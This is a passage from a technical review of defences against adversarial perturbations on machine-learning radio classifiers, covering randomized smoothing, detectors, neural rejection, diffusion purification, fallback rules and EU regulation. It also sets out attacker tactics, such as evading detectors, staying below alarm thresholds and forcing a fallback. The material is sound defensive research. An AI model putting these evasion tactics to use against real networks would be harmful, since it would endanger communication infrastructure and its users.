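Kim and colleagues tested two parts of this approach on VT-CNN2 and RML2016.10a. They first added noisy copies of each signal to the training data. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the classifier trained with ten copies and s = 0.001 or 0.005 was more accurate than the original at every perturbation power they tried. Much stronger noise made it less accurate. Adding more copies at s = 0.001 made it more resistant still but lengthened training.

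This is only data augmentation. The trained classifier runs once per signal and has no certified guarantee. Part of the benefit may be unrelated to attacks, since Kim and colleagues note that the network has more parameters than training signals, so extra data helps anyway.

They then added a vote at test time. The receiver makes 20 noisy copies of the received signal, compares the counts of the two most common labels, and gives no answer if the difference could easily be due to chance. In one example, the vote on a 64-QAM signal disguised as 16-QAM was 14 to 6 for 64-QAM, which was too close at the 5% level, so the classifier abstained. In another, the classifier correctly labelled all 20 copies of a 64-QAM signal disguised as 8PSK.

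Kim and colleagues call this a certified defence, but they do not report a certified radius. They test whether the leading label would still get the most votes with unlimited copies, but certification also requires a lower bound on pA. A vote of 15 to 5 would pass their test, yet at 95% confidence it gives a lower bound of only 0.54 and a radius of 0.11s. A unanimous vote of 20 gives a radius of only about 1.1s.

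A receiver can calculate a radius R around the received signal without having the clean signal. If the attacker's perturbation is smaller than R, the clean signal lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would have given it the same label. The receiver still has to know how strong the perturbation could be.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did calculate certified accuracy in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, using the same dataset and classifier with 10,000 noisy copies per signal. They added a low-pass filter because the legitimate signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while the energy of the perturbations they tested was spread more widely across frequencies. A filter applied after the noise counts as part of the classifier f, so the formula for R stays the same. If the filter comes before the noise, R must be divided by the filter's largest gain.

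In ordinary attack tests, filtering and added noise raised accuracy by about 19% under the fast gradient sign method and 18% under PGD. Zhang and colleagues describe no test against an attack designed to get through the filter, such as one that keeps the perturbation at low frequencies. If the stated noise level of 0.001 is the standard deviation, as in the formula, the certificate does not cover the tested attacks either, because its largest possible radius is 0.0032 and the weakest attack had a budget of 0.005. However, the paper also calls 0.001 the variance, which would allow a much larger radius, so the size of the guarantee is unclear.

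They conclude that smoothing outperforms adversarial training, but they measure this by certified accuracy. This measure favours models trained on noisy signals, because certification depends on how well a model classifies noisy copies of a signal. It does not show which defence would do better against a real attack. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) compares defences more directly by testing its own method, adversarial training and smoothing under the same four attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

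### What a certificate leaves out

The radius is a limit on received power, and an attacker can exceed it. In the earlier example, where a 1-watt transmitter is 1 km from the station and the attacker is 100 metres away, the attacker exceeds a limit of −30 dB by transmitting at more than 10 microwatts.

Ordinary changes in the channel can exceed the certified limit too. Rotating a signal by 10 degrees changes it by as much as a perturbation with a PSR of −15 dB, so a certificate at −30 dB covers a rotation of less than 2 degrees. The classifier may well handle larger rotations if its training data included them, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

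The proof applies to the trained classifier regardless of how it was trained. An attacker who poisoned the training data may have taught the classifier a wrong label that is stable under noise, and a backdoor trigger can be much larger than R. The proof also assumes that the receiver draws its noise independently of the attack. Because the number of copies is limited, there is a small chance that the calculated radius is too large, which was 0.1% per signal in the tests of Zhang and colleagues.

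Finally, a large radius doesn't mean that a classifier is accurate, since one that labelled every signal QPSK would have an unlimited radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the signals that a classifier labels correctly and with a large enough radius. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 classified 67% of images correctly, but only 49% with that guarantee. A radius of 3 required more noise, and the figures fell to 44% and 12%.

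## Detecting or removing perturbations, and safeguards outside the model

Adversarial training and randomised smoothing aim to make a model produce correct outputs on perturbed inputs. An operator can also add defences around the model without changing it. A detector rejects suspicious inputs, while a cleaner alters every input before it reaches the model. Other safeguards limit the harm when the model is wrong.

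Let f be the classifier, s(x) a suspicion score with threshold τ, and c a cleaner. To get past a detector, the attacker needs

f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) ≤ τ

To get past a cleaner, the attacker needs

f(c(x + δ)) ≠ y

An adaptive attack searches for a δ that meets the whole condition, which running AutoAttack on f alone does not do.

Rejecting inputs also gives some attackers a second way to succeed. A jammer who wants a monitoring station to lose track of a signal succeeds if the station mislabels the signal or rejects it without a label.

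### The cost of false alarms

At 1,000 decisions a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs raises about 10 false alarms a second, or 864,000 a day. If an attacker perturbs one input in a thousand and the detector catches 95% of those, only about 9% of its alarms are genuine. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 3.6 million, and confirming that rate would take more than ten million clean test inputs.

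An operator can wait for several alarms before acting, for instance five in ten consecutive inputs. If false alarms were independent, they would reach that threshold in only about one in 40 million groups of ten. They would reach it more often in practice because false alarms tend to cluster, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal. An attacker who knows the rule can also stay below the threshold by perturbing only four inputs in every ten.

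### Statistical tests on batches of signals

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed two early radio detectors. They used four formats from a RadioML dataset and attacked with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which cut their classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48.2%. One detector measures each signal's peak-to-average power ratio:

PAPR = max|xₖ|² / average|xₖ|²

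Attenuation and phase rotation do not change this ratio, but echoes do. The other detector measures the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread across several classes. Both detectors use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare a batch of received signals with a batch of clean ones. The test finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions and calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both batches came from the same distribution.

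With batches of 200 signals, the power test gave p-values below 0.0001 for attacked BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, and 0.014 for 16-QAM. With batches of 50, it missed the attack on 16-QAM (p = 0.24). It also gave p = 0.004 when comparing two clean batches of BPSK, which most testers would treat as an attack, raising a false alarm. The entropy test separated attacked from clean batches more clearly.

Both tests can reveal a sustained attack but cannot identify which signals the attacker perturbed. The attack was also not designed to evade the detectors. An attacker could keep a signal's peak and average power fixed without weakening the attack much, because this constrains only two quantities and leaves about 2,000 other numbers free.

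In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an autoencoder to reproduce signals in the same formats, then built the classifier from its encoder. This defence changes how the model is trained and does not filter its input at run time. The pre-trained classifier resisted the one-step attack better, even when the attacker used that classifier's gradients, but was slightly less accurate on clean signals. Pre-training also made attacks harder to detect. For 50 attacked 8PSK signals, the p-value of the output test rose from almost 0 to 0.5, probably because the classifier's outputs on attacked signals were less scattered.

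### Neural rejection

Neural rejection looks for unusual patterns inside the network. Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024), in *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, took the features ξ that VT-CNN2 computes in its last layers and passed them to a support vector machine, which scores each label by

S(ξ) = Σ αᵢ·yᵢ·exp(−γ‖ξ − ξᵢ‖²) + b

Here ξᵢ are the features of selected training signals, and yᵢ is +1 for signals with that label and −1 for the others. The values of αᵢ and b come from training, and γ controls how quickly a training signal's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training signals, every exponential is close to zero, so every score is close to b. The system rejects a signal if no label scores above a threshold.

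Zhang and colleagues also trained the network with added noise and smoothed labels. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct format from 1 to 0.909 and raises the target for each of the ten others from 0 to 0.009, which discourages overconfidence.

They optimised the attack through both the network and the support vector machine, and counted it as successful only if a wrong label also scored above the threshold. The table shows results on RML2016.10a at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, with the PSR measured at the classifier's input. The last row averages all nine formats that Zhang and colleagues report, including four not shown.

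| Format | No defence, −20 dB | Rejection, −20 dB | No defence, −10 dB | Rejection, −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-SSB | 16.5% | 98.5% | 0.1% | 59.2% |
| 64-QAM | 12.7% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 34.4% |
| BPSK | 64.4% | 65.5% | 0.2% | 7.0% |
| QPSK | 1.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PAM4 | 86.3% | 82.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Average of nine | 42.7% | 73.8% | 6.8% | 31.9% |

These figures count every rejected attack as a correct answer, so a system that rejected everything would score 100%. They measure how often the attacker failed to get a wrong label accepted, not how often the station identified the format. The defence also rejected 10% of the clean signals it would otherwise have labelled correctly, which could mean close to 100 false alarms a second at 1,000 decisions a second. The attack took only one gradient step, and more steps would probably lower the figures.

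*A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* optimised its perturbations against the whole system, including the rejector. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, the rejector raised accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, but it also rejected a tenth of the clean signals that had been classified correctly.

The same group tested a stronger attack, which ran PGD through the whole system, in *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024). The defence used adversarial training instead of noisy training data. Each training signal had its own perturbation limit, which grew only until the attack on that signal succeeded.

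Zhang and colleagues also retested an older detector that rejects signals its autoencoder reconstructs poorly. Its designers had tested it only with an attack on the classifier. The new attack pushes the signal towards a wrong label and, once the label is wrong, reduces the reconstruction error until the detector accepts the signal. Zhang and colleagues report that their hybrid outperformed the older system when both were set to reject 10% of clean signals. This test is much fairer than one that reuses the original attack. However, the new attack alternates between the two goals and may still lose progress, because a step that improves the reconstruction can restore the correct label.

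### Deleting the samples that mislead the classifier

*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* combines a detector with a cleaner:

1. A neural network decides whether a signal has been attacked.
2. If so, the defender examines a set of labelled signals that suffered the same attack. For each of the 128 sample positions, it estimates a Shapley value, which is the position's average contribution to the classifier's confidence in the correct label.
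3. The defender deletes the positions that do the most harm and retrains the classifier on the shortened signals.

On RML2016.10a, the detector recognised about 97% of clean signals as clean, which would mean about 30 false alarms a second at 1,000 decisions a second. It caught nearly all PGD attacks at medium and high strength but a smaller share of Carlini–Wagner attacks. With ε = 0.1, the full defence improved on the undefended classifier's accuracy by about 25% against the fast gradient sign method and 34% against PGD. Against Carlini–Wagner, it beat adversarial training and smoothing by more than 20%.

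The paper reports no attack optimised against both the detector and the deletion step. The defence also relies on the labelled signals being perturbed by the same attack as the unknown ones. An attacker who recognised the labelled signals could perturb them differently, causing the defender to delete useful samples and keep harmful ones.

### Cleaning with autoencoders and diffusion models

*Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* uses a denoising autoencoder to remove perturbations from the coordinates of 20 users before a model uses them to allocate power. The autoencoder significantly reduced how often one-step attacks and PGD made the model exceed a base station's power limit.

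The tests excluded attackers who know the autoencoder because such knowledge was considered unrealistic. But every layer of this autoencoder is linear, so the whole network is equivalent to one matrix and an offset. An attacker who obtained or estimated the matrix could include it in the gradient calculation with one extra multiplication.

Diffusion models offer a more elaborate way to clean inputs. The usual method adds random noise to drown the perturbation, then has the model remove both. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, from October 2026, leaves out the added noise. Its network trains on mixtures of a signal x and noise n,

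xₜ = t·x + (1 − t)·n

and learns to predict x. At run time, the defender treats the received signal as such a mixture with t = 0.85. A lower setting removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. Clean accuracy was 80.4% with t = 0.9, 70.0% with t = 0.85 and 37.7% with t = 0.7.

The table gives accuracy at t = 0.85 on RML2018.01a, with 24 modulation formats and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. If the signals have unit average power, limits of ε = 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to maximum PSRs of about −17 and −11 dB.

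| Attack | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 0.1 to 0.2 | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Iterative attack with momentum, ε = 0.1 to 0.2 | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack, ε = 0.1 to 0.2 | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool, 1 to 5 steps | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 1 to 9 iterations | 63.7% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training scored only 32.1% under the strongest Carlini–Wagner attack. However, the paper reports no attack optimised through the denoiser, and its results suggest that the perturbations were poorly suited to the defended system. AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD, yet did less damage than plain PGD. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner perturbations only just cross the bare classifier's decision boundary, so almost any later change to the signal may move it back across. If the attacks on the adversarially trained classifier used that classifier's own gradients, the comparison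 also unfairly favours the denoiser.

Research on images shows that measured accuracy can fall sharply when the attack accounts for the cleaner. DiffPure, a diffusion cleaner, originally reported 71.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. *ADBM* (2024) computed gradients through the entire process and reduced that to 45.8%. In *TARO* (2026), accuracy with two standard diffusion cleaners fell to 0.0% under an attack that uses slowly varying patterns, although the paper's own modified cleaner held up much better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports that accuracy with JPEG compression, a simpler cleaning method, dropped from 40.0% to 8.3% once the attacker knew about the compression.

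These cleaners were hard to test because they apply a network many times and add fresh randomness. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), this causes vanishing gradients, high memory use and noise, which hinder AutoAttack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that most evaluators therefore used an approximation instead of the cleaner's own gradients. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), treating the cleaner's output as equal to its input works for simple filters but not for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. The radio denoiser appears to run its six-layer network only once, without random noise, so an attack through it should be much easier to compute.

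Cleaning also takes time. The sped-up method in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) still takes 0.1 seconds per photograph. At 10 million samples per second, a 1,024-sample radio signal lasts 0.1 milliseconds, so a receiver that cleaned every signal would have to process nearly 10,000 a second. A small neural network for radio signals would be faster than an image model, but the JiT paper reports only the compute used for training, which was 1.2 GPU-hours compared with 14.7 for adversarial training.

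*Generative Diffusion Models for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a cleaner for semantic communication that adjusts the number of denoising steps to the current channel state information (CSI). This could save computation, but an attacker who corrupted the CSI might make the cleaner use too few steps.

### Safeguards that need not recognise a perturbation

Unpredictable pilots take away information the attacker needs. If an attacker adds a signal iₖ to the known pilot pₖ, the receiver's channel estimate becomes

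ĥₖ = (hₖ·pₖ + iₖ) / pₖ = hₖ + iₖ/pₖ

If the phase of pₖ varies randomly and the attacker does not know it, the division scrambles the shape of the perturbation but leaves its power unchanged. In the simulations by Zhai and colleagues, the trained perturbation did about 12 dB of damage, 5 dB more than noise aimed along the same path, so secret pilots might remove about 5 dB of that damage. However, the phone and base station would need a shared secret, and if a pilot serves many phones, any one of them could leak it.

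A receiver with several antennas can also filter out signals by direction. Write the received signal as r = h·x + g·d + n, where h and g are now vectors with one entry per antenna. If the receiver combines its antennas with weights w such that wᴴg = 0, the attacker's signal d disappears. The best such weights keep this share of the legitimate signal's power:

1 − |hᴴg|² / (‖h‖²·‖g‖²)

The receiver loses only 0.5 dB if the two channels are very different and the subtracted term is 0.1, but 10 dB if they are similar and the term is 0.9. These figures assume that the receiver can estimate g accurately. An attacker who moves or transmits briefly makes g harder to estimate, and a receiver with M antennas can fully cancel at most M − 1 independent single-antenna attackers. If a transmitter adds a perturbation to disguise its own signal, filtering cannot remove it, because the signal and the perturbation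 arrive through the same channel.

An attacker has to deceive several systems consistently if their measurements are independent. The two-receiver simulations by Kim and colleagues support comparing labels from monitoring stations in different places, unless the attacker knows the channels to all of them. Two xApps that read the same database entry are not independent, because one false record misleads both.

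Operators can limit the actions a model is able to take, whatever its input. For example, a power-saving rApp might be allowed to switch off only one cell at a time, and only if neighbouring cells have enough spare capacity. The results of an attack that Gajjar and colleagues ran in an emulator support such a rule. The rule must use load measurements that the attacker cannot alter, or the same false data will both mislead the model and pass the check. Limits on an operations agent's tools apply the same principle.

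### Fallback, and how an attacker could force it

If a safeguard raises an alarm, the network can switch to a conventional algorithm. This limits the damage to the performance difference between the two algorithms, as long as the conventional one still works under the interference. Based on Deutsche Telekom's laboratory results for learned channel estimation, switching would reduce uplink throughput by about 9 to 13%, at most half the loss that pilot injection caused in simulation.

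A badly chosen trigger for switching off the learned model would make the model useless. If one alarm switches it off for a second, and the detector has a 1% false-positive rate and checks 1,000 decisions a second, the chance of a second without false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the model would almost never run.

An operator could instead fall back to the conventional algorithm when more than 30 of the last 1,000 inputs raise alarms, since clean inputs would raise 10 on average. But an attacker could then force the fallback by sending obvious perturbations on just over 2% of inputs. This attack requires no knowledge of the model and may take less power than jamming. It does the most harm when the conventional algorithm is slow, as with exact power allocation, because a sudden rise in its use could overload the processor.

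Operators can reduce the harm by falling back only for the affected phone or cell and running the learned model in the background until its alarms stop. Liang and Zhang argue that O-RAN's modular design makes it easier to isolate or update one component without replacing the whole system.

### Legal duties and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, once the Act's rules for those systems apply. Where appropriate, the systems will have to include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The Act does not set a perturbation size or a minimum robust accuracy.

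Few of the models in a communication network may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The relevant category covers safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. A channel estimator that only improves throughput would probably fall outside it, and the Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, such as many intrusion detectors. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes many modulation classifiers. The NIS 2 Directive gives telecom operators in the EU a general duty to manage security risks, but it does not prescribe tests for adversarial perturbations.

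The US standards institute NIST offers voluntary guidance in its report AI 100-2, which defines evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks and discusses the limits of known defences. TS 104 223, from the European standards body ETSI, is closer to a checklist and sets baseline security requirements for AI systems from design to retirement. These requirements use the word "shall", but they bind a company only if a law, regulator or contract adopts them.

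The same applies to the telecom specifications, which mainly protect access to models and data. 3GPP's 5G security specification, TS 33.501, includes rules on which network functions may obtain learned models and analytics data. The O-RAN Alliance's threat analysis lists poisoned training data and altered models as threats, and its security specification requires the authentication and access controls described earlier. An operator that wants a supplier to prove robustness against an adaptive attack would probably have to write a test for this into the contract.
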